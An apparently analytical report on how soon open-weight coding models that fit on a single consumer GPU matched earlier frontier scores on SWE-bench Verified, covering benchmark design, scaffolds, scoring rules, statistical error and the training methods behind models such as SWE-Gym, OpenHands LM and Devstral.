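# When models that run on a consumer GPU matched earlier frontier scores in agentic coding, 2024 to 2026

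## What counts as a consumer-GPU model matching a frontier score?

In agentic coding, an AI language model programs over many steps, reading files, running commands, editing code and checking the result. Frontier models, the most capable at any given date, mostly run in data centers. Smaller models can run at home on one gaming graphics card, or GPU. Since 2024, some of them have reached agentic coding scores that frontier models set months before.

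For example, Qwen3.6-27B matched Claude Sonnet 4.5's reported score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software problems. Anthropic's launch post from September 2025, *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, reports that the model fixed 77.2% of them. Alibaba Cloud's announcement, *Qwen3.6-27B*, lists the same score for its model, which the Chinese company's Qwen team released in April 2026. Anyone can download Qwen3.6-27B, and its compressed form fits on one gaming card.

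People track these matches because no provider can monitor or shut off a model running on a privately owned GPU. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the usual delay between a frontier score and a consumer-GPU match at 6 to 12 months, using four general measures such as science questions and user ratings. It also said that small open models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, so the delay in practice may be somewhat longer.

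### One task, from issue to hidden tests

Every task in SWE-bench Verified comes from an issue on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. An issue reports a fault or requests a change. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes an example from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user gave the text `(2*x)/(x-1)` to the function `kernS`, which should turn text into an algebraic expression, and got an error because the function used a variable, `kern`, before assigning it a value. SymPy's developers fixed the fault and added a test for it.

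The model under test receives the text of the issue and SymPy's code as it stood before the fix, but not the developers' fix or their test. A language model by itself only produces text, so it needs a scaffold (also called a harness), a program that sends it prompts, runs the commands it writes and returns the output to it. The choice of scaffold alone can change a score by many points.

Anthropic published the log of a typical run by the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a different task. The scaffold gave the model two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The model looked through the project's folders, then wrote a short script to reproduce the fault and ran it. The script produced the reported error, so the model edited the source code and ran the script again. It submitted its work after 12 steps. Other runs took more than a hundred steps,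 and some ended only when the model filled its context window.

After the submission, the grader runs two groups of tests on the edited code. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass on the developers' repaired version. For SymPy, the new test checks that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` gives `2*x/(x-1)`. Tests in the second group passed before the repair and must still pass, which catches edits that break working code. The model gets credit for a task only if every test in both groups passes. Each of the 500 tasks is therefore worth 0.2 percentage points, and a score of 77.2% means the model solved 386 of them.

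### How OpenAI picked the 500 tasks

The original SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks from twelve Python projects, according to Harbor, a framework for running agent benchmarks. Some were close to impossible. One was based on an issue about a function in the scikit-learn library that ignored its `copy` setting. To pass the hidden test, the repaired code had to raise a warning with exact wording, although the issue did not ask for a warning. The developers had settled the wording in a discussion that the model could not see.

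In August 2024 OpenAI worked with the creators of SWE-bench to release a cleaner subset of the benchmark. It had hired 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 random tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and on how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI used the harshest of the three ratings and removed every task that scored 2 or 3 on either measure. Vague issues affected 38.3% of the tasks, and unfair tests affected 61.1%. After also removing tasks with a few other defects, OpenAI had discarded 68.3% of the tasks and had about 540 left. It kept as many as it could of those that would take a developer more than an hour, then chose the rest at random to reach 500.

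GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model at the time, scored 16% on the original set and 33.2% on the new one. The new set has a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the screening mostly removed impossible tasks rather than merely hard ones.

SWE-bench Verified tests a narrow kind of programming. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Epoch AI, 2025), Brand and Denain found that nearly half of the issues come from the web framework Django and over 80% come from five projects. About 87% of the issues are bug fixes. The developers who screened the tasks judged that an experienced engineer would need under 15 minutes for 39% of them and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. The actual fixes changed an average of five lines of code in the first group and 14 in the second.

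The score leaves out other programming languages, most work on new features, and nearly all tasks that take longer than a morning. It also leaves out design and the interpretation of vague requests, which the screening deliberately removed. A patch can pass and still contain a new bug that the tests don't cover. A high score is good evidence that a model can make small, well-described repairs to Python code, provided that the tasks are sound and the model did not learn the answers in training.

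### Which models count

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that its developer adjusts during training. A model has open weights if anyone can download them and run the model. Anthropic has not released the weights of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so nobody can run it at home, whatever its size. Quantization makes a model smaller by storing each weight in fewer bits, often 4 instead of 16. This rounds the weights, so a score for the full-precision model may not hold for the quantized one.

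Qwen3.6-27B is a dense model, so it uses all of its 27 billion parameters for every token (a word or piece of a word). A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into blocks called experts, and a small component picks a few of them for each token. The parameters used for a given token are called active parameters. Qwen puts both the total and active counts in the names of its mixture-of-experts models, so Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters in total and about 3 billion active.

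A low active parameter count saves computation, so the model runs faster, but it does not save memory, because the next token may need different experts and all of them have to stay in memory. Epoch AI observes that mixture-of-experts models do better than dense models with the same number of active parameters, and worse than dense models with the same total. Qwen's own results fit this. A copy of its model card, Hugging Face's *Qwen3.6 27B UD MLX 3bit*, lists 73.4% on SWE-bench Verified for the 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and 77.2% for the 27-billion-parameter dense model.

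In this report, a consumer GPU is a gaming card with at most 32 GB of memory, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 (24 GB) or RTX 5090 (32 GB). A consumer-GPU model is an open-weight model whose quantized weights fit on one such card. In practice, that means up to about 32 billion parameters for a dense model and about 35 billion in total for a mixture-of-experts model. Epoch AI set a higher limit of 40 billion for the RTX 5090, but it assumed a context of only about 8,000 tokens. Coding agents need 128,000 or more (Mavrin, 2026, *In harmony with gpt-oss*), and a longer context takes up more memory.

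A model with 80 billion total parameters and 3 billion active ones falls outside the definition because its weights take up about 43 GB at 4 bits, more than any gaming card can hold. People can still run one on a gaming PC by keeping some of the weights in system memory, and the loss of speed may be bearable because so few parameters are active. This is a real way to run a model privately, but it depends on the rest of the computer as much as on the card, so these models should be listed separately rather than ignored.

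### Rules for dating a match

A frontier mark is the score that a frontier model set at its release. A consumer-GPU model matches that mark if its published score on the same benchmark is at least as high. The lag is the time between the frontier model's release and the release of the first consumer-GPU model to match it. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025 (Fortune, *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it says can build software*, 2025). If no earlier small model reached 77.2%, the lag behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 is between six and seven months.

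A model's score is sometimes published after its release. OpenAI's 33.2% for GPT-4o is for the version released on 13 May 2024, three months before SWE-bench Verified existed. The lag still starts in May, because that is when people could first use the model.

Small models are hard to classify when their reported scores rise after release. Mavrin lists Qwen3.5-27B at 72.4%, citing Qwen's model card of February 2026. The later card for Qwen3.6, in the copy on Hugging Face, lists the same model at 75.0%. Qwen may have changed its scaffold or settings in between. The model would fall short of a frontier score of 74% on the first figure and match it on the second. The fairest treatment is to date the model by its release and also give the score's date if it came later, because nobody had the better result on release day.

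A model's score depends partly on how many attempts it gets at each task. A single-attempt score is the share of tasks solved when the model gets one attempt at each. For a selected score, the developer runs the model several times on each task and picks one solution to submit. Anthropic published both kinds for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The single-attempt score, 77.2%, is an average over ten trials. For the selected score, 82.0%, Anthropic ran several attempts in parallel, discarded those that broke tests already visible in the project, and had a separate scoring model choose among the rest.

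Small models may have even more to gain from selection. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus ran DeepSWE-preview, a coding model with 32 billion parameters, ten times on the whole benchmark. The model solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, but 52.9% if one success in five attempts was enough. A perfect selection method would therefore add 18.5 points without any change to the model. Comparing a small model's selected score with a frontier model's single-attempt score would produce matches that are due to selection, so both scores must be obtained the same way. Mavrin restarted runs that crashed when the model ran out of room for text, but the result still counts as single-attempt because nobody chose among finished solutions.

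Most first claims rest on vendor scores, which the model's developer publishes, and an independent score may come months later or never. Sometimes the two agree. OpenAI reported 60.7% for its open model gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, and Mavrin got 60.4% in 2026 with a scaffold built to suit the model. For Devstral Small 2, the French company Mistral reported 68.0%, but the benchmark's public leaderboard lists 56.4%. These two scores come from different scaffolds, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that the vendor cheated.

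This report counts vendor scores as matches and labels them as vendor scores. Requiring independent scores would leave too few models to date any matches, and most frontier scores also come from vendors. Independent scores have complications too. SWE-bench's main leaderboard mixes simple agents with multi-attempt systems, while a separate leaderboard, Bash Only, compares the models themselves. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* covers only the 484 tasks that Epoch has validated on its own machines, and the other 16 can account for up to 3.2 points of a score on all 500.

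### How far off a score can be

A score on 500 tasks is an estimate. Another 500 issues of the same kind would have given a somewhat different number. If a model solves a share p of n tasks, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 60% on 500 tasks this is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) = √0.00048 ≈ 0.022,

or about 2.2 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, roughly 4.3 points, so a score of 60% is compatible with anything from about 56% to 64%. Mavrin arrived at nearly the same width by another route, drawing new samples from the 500 results a thousand times over. For the 60.4% of gpt-oss-20b, this gave an interval from 56.2% to 64.8%. At 77.2% the interval is a little narrower, about 3.7 points either way.

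A match compares two such scores, each with its own error. If the two models had been tested on separate sets of 500 tasks, the standard error of the gap between their scores would be 2.2 × √2, or about 3.1 points, and only a gap of six points or more would be convincing evidence of a real difference.

It helps that both models face the same tasks. Evan Miller, in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), recommends comparing two models question by question, so that only the tasks on which they disagree affect the result. Suppose that model A solves 310 of 500 tasks and model B solves 300, a gap of two points, and that A solved 40 tasks that B missed while B solved 30 that A missed. The standard error of the gap is then about √70 / 500, or 1.7 points, and the 95% interval runs from −1.3 to +5.3, so B may well be the better model. A two-point gap would be statistically significant only if the models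 disagreed on no more than about 26 of the 500 tasks.

Two runs of the same model give different results on more tasks than that. Bjarnason and colleagues tested Devstral 2, a larger open model, and found that it solved 76.2% of tasks at least once in five attempts but only 49.1% all five times. It therefore had mixed results on about 27% of tasks, or about 135. A task that the model solves with probability p gives mixed results over five runs with probability 5p(1 − p)(1 − p(1 − p)), and over two runs with probability 2p(1 − p). The second probability is always between 40% and 53% of the first, so two runs of Devstral 2 should differ on about 54 to 72 tasks even if nothing changes between them.

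In one of their cases, they gave Qwen3-32B the same Django task twice with the temperature, which controls randomness in word choice, set to zero. The first 93 tokens were identical. From the 94th, one run continued with a plan to search for a certain class and the other with a plan to check the source code. The first run searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task. Even at temperature zero, small differences in rounding and in how the hardware groups its work can change which token the model picks.

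Across twelve combinations of model, scaffold and setting, each run ten times, the best and worst runs of a combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. At the typical level of noise, an evaluator needs about nine runs of each model to detect a true difference of two points, and about 36 to detect a difference of one point. Few published scores are based on close to that many runs, though Anthropic ran ten trials for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Alibaba Cloud does not report the number of runs behind Qwen3.6-27B's score of 77.2%, but it states that several of its other figures are averages of five runs.

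The two models are too close on this test to tell from the published figures which is ahead. The same uncertainty affects the dates. By Qwen's own later figures, Qwen3.5-27B from February 2026 scores 75.0% and Qwen3.6-27B from April scores 77.2%. If the frontier score to match were 76%, the April model would be the first to reach it, but a lucky run could have put the February model there and shortened the lag by two months. When a small model scores within about three points of a frontier score, above or below, it makes more sense to call the result a tie and treat the date as approximate.

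## When did such a model first match GPT-4o and the June 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet?

In March 2025, two models with 32 billion parameters scored above both GPT-4o and the June 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-benchVerified. GPT-4o was then about ten months old, and the Claude model was about nine months old. Mistral's better-known Devstral Small 1.0 came out in May 2025 and beat GPT-4o and that Claude model by more than 13 points.

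The date moves to April or May under stricter rules for single-attempt scores. If selected scores count, a model from December 2024 scored within six tasks of GPT-4o.

### How the two frontier models got their scores

OpenAI ran GPT-4o once in each of several open-source scaffolds, with default settings where it could, and reported the best result, which was 33.2% with a scaffold called Agentless. Most agent scaffolds let the model decide what to do next, but Agentless takes it through fixed stages of finding the faulty code, writing patches and choosing one. According to *Thinking Longer, Not Larger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025), Agentless submits the candidate patch that turns up most often. GPT-4o's score therefore includes some selection among patches, even though OpenAI ran the whole process only once.

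GPT-4o scored much lower in SWE-agent, a scaffold that leaves each step to the model. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) lists 23.0% for it there, and 38.8% for a different Agentless result. The mark here is 33.2% because OpenAI published that score with the benchmark, but a date that holds only at that mark is not very reliable.

Anthropic released the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June 2024, before SWE-bench Verified existed. It published the model's score on that benchmark four months later, when it launched an upgraded model under the same name. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* gives 33.4% for the June version, with one attempt per task. Anthropic tested both versions in the same two-tool scaffold, which it had tuned for the newer one. This may have lowered the June version's score, but probably not by much, since Yang and colleagues list 33.6% for it in another scaffold,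 SWE-agent.

The two scores are one task apart, at 166 and 167 out of 500. A small model that matches one will nearly always match the other, so in practice the two lags differ only in their starting dates.

### Small models before agent training

The usual starting point for small coding agents was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model that Alibaba released in November 2024. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested it in OpenHands, an open-source scaffold that gives the model a command line and a file editor. The model solved 35 of the 500 tasks (7.0%). Other groups' tests gave similar results. *Skywork-SWE* (2025) reports 6.4%, and the gain that Yang and colleagues report implies that the model scored 6.8% before their training.

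The untrained model repeated the same action three times in a row in 29.4% of the tasks, and in 9.5% it finished without changing any code. Yet Ma and colleagues list a score of 25.6% for the same model in Agentless, where the scaffold decides the order of work. So the model could already write many of the repairs but mainly couldn't run a long session by itself, which helps explain why training on a few hundred successful sessions improved it so much.

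### SWE-Gym, December 2024

Pan and colleagues had stronger models attempt a set of programming tasks, kept the runs that passed the tests, and trained the small model to reproduce those runs step by step. The method was simple, but the tasks were hard to get because each one needs an old version of a project, installed so that its tests run. The training portion of SWE-bench has about 19,000 issues but no working installations.

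Pan and colleagues built 2,438 such tasks from 11 Python projects, none of which appear in SWE-bench. The installations took about 200 hours of human work. GPT-4o and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 491 successful runs of about 19 turns each. Training on these runs raised Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's score from 7.0% to 20.6%. The score was still rising when the team ran out of runs, and they said their computing budget, rather than a shortage of tasks, had limited the number of runs.

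The method failed without a stronger teacher. When Pan and colleagues added 868 successful runs from their own trained model to the training data, the score on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 easier tasks, fell from 15.3% to 8.7%.

They also trained a second copy of the 32-billion-parameter model as a verifier, which reads the record of a run and estimates the probability that the run succeeded. When the verifier chose among 16 runs per task, the score rose to 32.0%. At least one of the 16 runs was correct on 42.8% of the tasks, so the verifier chose a failed run on about a quarter of the tasks that had a correct one.

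The system solved 160 tasks (32.0%), six fewer than GPT-4o, which is a tie under the three-point rule. Agentless, the method behind GPT-4o's score, also chooses among patches, but its vote is a much lighter procedure than 16 full sessions followed by a trained judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score is for a single attempt, and the system's comparable score of 20.6% is far below it.

### Two matches in March 2025

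Ma and colleagues at Alibaba set out to make a model that could run on "a single GPU" and compete with much larger ones. They noted that a 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits needs 21 GB and fits on an RTX 4090. They collected 9,000 issues from 300 projects outside SWE-bench. Their teacher model was DeepSeek-R1, a very large open-weight model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers.

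They filtered the teacher model's work stage by stage. The teacher had to pick the files that the developers had changed and edit the same places in them. Its script for reproducing the bug had to show the error on the old code but not on the repaired code. They also dropped issues that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B could already solve on the first try. If a run went wrong only at the last stage, they kept the earlier stages as training data.

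The resulting model, SWE-Reasoner, scored 37.6% with one submitted solution. Without the filtering it scored 33.0%. In another test, Ma and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning with short reasoning by the October 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the score dropped to 28.8%. Claude was the stronger coder by their figures, so the small model seems to have gained more from long reasoning than from a better teacher.

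The result rose to 46.0% when the system explored up to eight candidates per task and selected one. One scoring model discarded weak choices of file and location along the way, tests checked the finished patches, and another scoring model ranked the remaining patches.

There are two reservations about calling SWE-Reasoner the first match. First, its scaffold moves through set stages, which makes it more like GPT-4o's setup than Claude's, although the model runs its own test script and revises the patch if the test fails. Second, Ma and colleagues state that they released the model, but their paper is better evidence for the date of the result than for when the weights could be downloaded.

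The other March model's release has no such problem. *Introducing OpenHands LM 32B* (Wang, 2025) announced downloadable weights on 31 March and a score of 37.2%. Xingyao Wang had been one of the two lead researchers on SWE-Gym, and OpenHands LM used the same method with more computing power. An existing agent attempted many tasks, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was then trained on the successes. OpenHands LM ran in the ordinary OpenHands scaffold, where the model chooses its own steps.

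Before Devstral came out, Wang advertised the model for a single RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020 with 24 GB of memory. But Wang called the model a research preview and warned that it sometimes repeated steps, might do worse on work other than GitHub issues, and could degrade under heavy quantization.

Its score of 37.2% may not be a single-attempt result. The post describes Wang's method as an "iterative evaluation protocol", which probably means that the scaffold restarted some tasks. If it restarted only runs that ended without a usable patch, the result still counts as single-attempt, as Mavrin's does despite restarts after crashes. If it restarted runs for any other reason, the score is somewhat too high for this comparison.

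### Cheaper tasks, more training data

Most code changes on GitHub have no well-written issue attached. For *R2E-Gym* (April 2025), Jain, Singh and colleagues therefore had a language model write the missing issue from each code change and the tests that failed before it. This produced more than 8,100 tasks, 4,578 of them from projects outside SWE-bench.

Written issues of this kind were as good for training as real ones. Models trained on 400 runs of each scored 27.8% and 28.0%. The final model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B trained on 3,321 successful runs from the October 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 34.4% on a single attempt. It solved five more tasks than the June Claude model and six more than GPT-4o. This meets the definition of a match, but the differences are too small to be statistically significant.

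The selected score was far higher, 51.0% with 26 runs per task. Jain and colleagues got there by combining two ways of choosing:

- A trained model interacted with the project and wrote ten new tests, and each patch earned a point for every test it passed. Patches that broke more of the project's existing tests than their rivals got nothing. Choosing this way alone gave 43.7%.
- A smaller model read the whole record of a run and answered yes or no to whether it had succeeded. The rating was the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". This alone gave 42.8%.

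Each method had a weakness that more runs could not fix. On most tasks, fewer than 20% of the new tests distinguished correct patches from wrong ones, so many patches tied. The reading model relied heavily on the agent's own comments, and a confident claim of success could mislead it. It did worse, at 37.6%, when given only the finished patches. The combined method first kept the runs with the best ratings, then added up their test points and used the ratings to break ties.

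For 64.4% of the tasks, at least one of the 26 runs was correct. But someone at home would need 26 runs for every issue, plus the test writing, to benefit from choosing among them.

Yang and colleagues made tasks cheaper still. They installed each project once, in its current version, and then put bugs into it. Some bugs came from a language model rewriting a function, and others from automatic edits such as removing a condition or changing an operator. They also undid old bug fixes and combined several bugs into one task. A bug became a task if it broke an existing test, and a language model then wrote an issue for it. This produced 50,137 tasks from 128 projects for about $1,360 and about 20 hours of one person's work. They left out all twelve SWE-bench projects.

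Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, attempted about 8,700 of these tasks, and 36% of its attempts succeeded. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 5,016 of the successful runs to produce SWE-agent-LM-32B, which scored 40.2% on a single attempt in SWE-agent. The paper is dated April, and SWE-bench lists the release as May.

The amount of training data changed and the teacher was newer, so it's hard to say how much each contributed. When Yang and colleagues trained their model on only 500 runs from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it scored 28.2%. SWE-Gym had reached 20.6% with about as many runs, so the tasks or the scaffold must have helped too.

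Two more groups trained the same base model in OpenHands and published in June 2025. *Skywork-SWE* reports 38.0% after training on 8,209 runs, and *SWE-Dev* (2025) reports 36.6%, 3.4 points above GPT-4o. Both came too late to be first, but they make it unlikely that the spring results were due to luck.

### Devstral Small 1.0, May 2025

In May 2025, Mistral released Devstral Small 1.0, a 24-billion-parameter model developed with All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands. Its reported score was 46.8%. At launch, Mistral advertised it as able to run on a single RTX 4090 or a Mac with 32 GB of memory, and the licence allowed commercial use.

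With 24 billion parameters, the model fits on a consumer GPU more easily than the 32-billion-parameter models do. At 4 bits, its weights take up about 12 GB before overhead, which leaves nearly half of a 24 GB card for the long context that an agent builds up. By Ma and colleagues' figure, a 32-billion-parameter model leaves about 3 GB.

In its announcement, Mistral compared Devstral's score with those of larger models and reported that it beat GPT-4.1-mini, a small budget model that OpenAI had released in April, by more than 20 points. This is only weak evidence of how Devstral compared with frontier models, because GPT-4.1-mini scored below GPT-4o on this benchmark and its result came from OpenAI's own scaffold.

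The comparison with large open models is better, because all the models ran in OpenHands. DeepSeek-V3-0324, which has 671 billion parameters and is 28 times the size of Devstral, scored 38.8% there according to Wang, 8 points below Devstral. Yang and colleagues list 34.4% for Qwen3-235B-A22B. But Mistral had trained Devstral for this kind of task, together with the makers of OpenHands, while the two larger models were general-purpose. The result is good evidence that specialized training can make up for a large difference in size on GitHub issues, but much weaker evidence that Devstral was better at programming overall.

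None of this much affects the comparison with the two 2024 scores. Devstral solved 234 tasks, 67 more than the June Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that lead is statistically significant regardless of which tasks both models solved. Mistral replaced the model with Devstral Small 1.1 two months after releasing it.

### Which model was first?

The table counts calendar months from May 2024 for GPT-4o and from June 2024 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Every score in it comes from the model's developer.

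| Model | Release | Single attempt | Selected | Months after GPT-4o | Months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym 32B | December 2024 | 20.6% | 32.0% (16 runs) | 7 | 6 |
| SWE-Reasoner 32B | March 2025 | 37.6% | 46.0% (budget of 8) | 10 | 9 |
| OpenHands LM 32B | March 2025 | 37.2%, perhaps with retries | none | 10 | 9 |
| R2E-Gym 32B | April 2025 | 34.4% | 51.0% (26 runs) | 11 | 10 |
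| SWE-agent-LM-32B | May 2025 | 40.2% | none | 12 | 11 |
| Devstral Small 1.0 (24B) | May 2025 | 46.8% | none | 12 | 11 |

On single-attempt scores, SWE-Reasoner and OpenHands LM were the first to match GPT-4o and the June 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each scored more than three points above both, so neither result is a tie. They appeared in the same month, so the lag is the same whichever came first. If SWE-Reasoner is excluded because it uses fixed stages, and OpenHands LM because its score may include retries, the first match is R2E-Gym in April.

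SWE-agent-LM-32B has the stronger statistical case. SWE-Reasoner solved 21 more tasks than the June Claude model, but that lead is significant only if fewer than about 115 tasks were solved by exactly one of the two models. The actual number may well be higher. SWE-agent-LM-32B solved 34 more tasks than the Claude model, which would be significant even with 300 such tasks. It also beats the higher Agentless figure for GPT-4o, 38.8%, though only by 1.4 points.

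Selected scores also give March 2025, when SWE-Reasoner reached 46.0%. If a near miss counts as a match, SWE-Gym matched GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's release. Counting near misses is the only rule that shortens the lag by much, and it does so only for GPT-4o.

All of these small models had specialized training, and most of their teacher models were newer than the models they helped to match. The training data for SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym included runs by the October 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and SWE-agent-LM-32B was trained on output from Claude 3.7 Sonnet less than three months after that model's release. Part of the lag was therefore the time it took for better frontier models to appear and for researchers to collect their output. SWE-Reasoner is an exception because its teacher had open weights.

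## When did one match the October 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet?

Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the frontier score to 49.0% on 22 October 2024. Mistral's Devstral Small 1.1 was the first consumer-GPU model to pass that score on a single attempt. It scored 53.6% and was released on 10 July 2025, about eight and a half months after Claude. Mistral's previous version had come within 11 tasks of Claude in May, close enough to call a tie. Two more small models passed 49.0% within four weeks of Devstral Small 1.1's release, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which beat it by almost 12 points.

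### Claude's 49.0% and o3-mini's 49.3%

Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) reports the 49.0%, or 245 of the 500 tasks. According to Anthropic, the best result on the benchmark's public leaderboard that day was 45.2%.

The two-tool scaffold was simple, but Anthropic put a lot of effort into making its tools hard to misuse. The editing tool accepted only full file paths, because models made mistakes with relative paths after changing folders. To change code, the model supplied the old text and the new text, and the tool made the replacement only if the old text occurred exactly once in the file. Otherwise the model got an error message and could try again.

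Anthropic expected the model to score higher with a more specialized scaffold. Anthropic also found that the model failed some tasks only because of faults in the test setup. The score is therefore probably a little below what the model could have reached at the time.

OpenAI's o3-mini, a low-cost model that reasons at length before it answers, came out on 31 January 2025 and scored nearly the same. A chart in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts its score at 49.3%, the figure The Decoder reported when o3-mini launched. The chart description in the launch post by OpenAI (2025) gives 48.9%, about two tasks fewer. OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 tasks because they did not run on its systems. On the full set, the 49.3% could have been anything from 47.0% to 51.6%, depending on how many of the 23 o3-mini solved.

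The scaffold creates more doubt than the missing tasks. The launch post doesn't identify the scaffold behind o3-mini's headline score of 49.3%, and it also lists scores of 39% with Agentless and 61% with OpenAI's internal tools. SWE-agent-LM-32B had passed 39% by May 2025, but no consumer-GPU model came near 61% on a single attempt before August. OpenAI itself compared its open models with the 49.3% score, but that score is a much less solid reference point than Claude's 49.0%.

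### Was there a match before July 2025?

Two published comparisons suggest that no small model had matched the October 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet by early July 2025. In the June 2025 table in *Skywork-SWE*, the highest score for a model of 32 billion parameters or fewer is 46.8%, by Devstral Small 1.0. A table in Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), from 2 July, also ranks Devstral as the best small model on a single attempt, at 46.6%. Both groups listed Devstral even though it beat their own models, so they probably did not leave out a stronger rival on purpose.

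Devstral Small 1.0 scored 2.2 points below the October 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a gap small enough to count as a tie. It may therefore have matched Claude on this test by May 2025, seven months after Claude's release.

### DeepSWE-Preview and learning without a teacher

Together AI, a cloud computing company, and a team called Agentica built DeepSWE-Preview from the open-weight model Qwen3-32B. The small models of that spring had mostly learned by copying successful runs of stronger models. DeepSWE-Preview learned without such examples, through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the behavior behind successful attempts more likely.

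Training used about 4,500 problems from R2E-Gym. Each round had 64 problems with eight attempts at each, so 512 separate copies of software projects ran at once. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if the edited code passed a selection of tests within five minutes, and 0 otherwise.

The method then compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same problem. If attempt i out of n earns the reward rᵢ, its advantage is

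Aᵢ = rᵢ − (sum of the other rewards) / (n − 1).

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. Each success has an advantage of 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86, and each failure has one of 0 − 2/7, or about −0.29. Training then makes the text of the successful attempts more likely and the text of the failures less likely. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This probably explains why the team made little progress with training tasks from SWE-Gym and SWE-smith, where the model often failed every attempt.

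The team also ignored attempts that ran out of time, steps or context, even if the code was correct. A model can find the right fix early by chance and then keep editing unrelated files, and rewarding that attempt would teach it to do the same again. With this rule, the model wrote less at each step but took more steps. By the end of training, it used around 2,000 tokens on a step where it had to locate a bug, and only 100 to 200 on running a script.

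About 200 rounds of training raised the score from 23% to 42.2%, averaged over 16 runs. The training took six days on 64 data-center GPUs. Together AI also tried reinforcement learning on copies of Qwen3-32B that had first been trained on runs by Claude models, but these did not improve after 100 rounds.

DeepSWE-Preview was still almost seven points short of Claude, and Bjarnason and colleagues later measured only 34.4% for it. The model's size did not cause this shortfall. Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* reports that the same base model later reached 59.4% on a single attempt, after training on successful runs by a Qwen model with 480 billion parameters. That project collected 155,000 successful runs, compared with a few thousand for the models of spring 2025.

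Using R2E-Gym's combination of written tests and a trained judge to select one run per task, DeepSWE-Preview reached 57.9% with eight runs to choose from and 59.0% with 16. At least one of the 16 runs was correct on 71.0% of the tasks.

### Devstral Small 1.1

Mistral AI released Devstral Small 1.1 on 10 July 2025, according to its documentation page, *Devstral Small 1.1* (2025). The model card, also titled *Devstral Small 1.1*, reports a score of 53.6%. The model has the same size (24 billion parameters), base model (Mistral Small 3.1) and scaffold (OpenHands) as version 1.0, so most of the 6.8-point gain probably came from better training.

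Most of what is known about that training concerns version 1.0. Wang and Neubig write in *Devstral* that it learned from real GitHub issues, and VentureBeat reports that Mistral used reinforcement learning. Version 1.1's training was presumably similar but perhaps more varied, since Mistral says the model works better with other prompts and scaffolds.

Devstral Small 1.1 was probably ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on this test. It solved 268 tasks, 23 more than Claude, but the lead is statistically significant only if fewer than about 138 tasks were solved by exactly one of the two models. The models are unrelated, so they should differ on more tasks than the 54 to 72 expected between two runs of Devstral 2.

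Mistral's comparison table does not show the match because the only Claude model it includes is Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's smaller and cheaper model of the same generation, which scored 40.6%.

### Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B

Qwen's small coding model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct, followed on 31 July 2025 with a score of 51.6%, according to its entry on lmlearning.cn, a Chinese site that draws mainly on developers' own figures. The programmer Simon Willison posted about trying it the same day.

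Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B has 30.5 billion parameters but uses only 3.3 billion for each token, according to Qwen, with 8 of its 128 experts active at a time. Devstral uses all of its 24 billion, about seven times as many. Using less computation per token matters more for an agent than for a chatbot, because a coding session can take dozens of steps. Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B also saves computation by answering without a separate stage of written reasoning.

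An independent test supports the score. The cloud company Nebius ran the model in OpenHands. *OpenHands trajectories with Qwen3 Coder 480B* reports that it scored 51.9% with a limit of 100 turns and 50.0% with a limit of 500. But Nebius had to add code to fix frequent formatting errors in the model's tool calls, which the 480-billion-parameter version did not need. Without that code, the small model would probably have scored lower in the same version of OpenHands.

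At 51.6%, the model solved 258 tasks, 13 more than Claude, a gap small enough to count as a tie. Nebius's figures also support a tie. They cover 484 tasks, and if the model had failed all 16 others, its two scores would be 50.2% and 48.4%, one above Claude's and one below.

Nebius also tested a general-purpose Qwen model of the same size and design, which scored 25.2% with the 100-turn limit. Specialized training had roughly doubled the score. In a passage that Willison quotes, Qwen described training the larger Qwen3-Coder with reinforcement learning in 20,000 programming environments at once. The small model may have had similar training.

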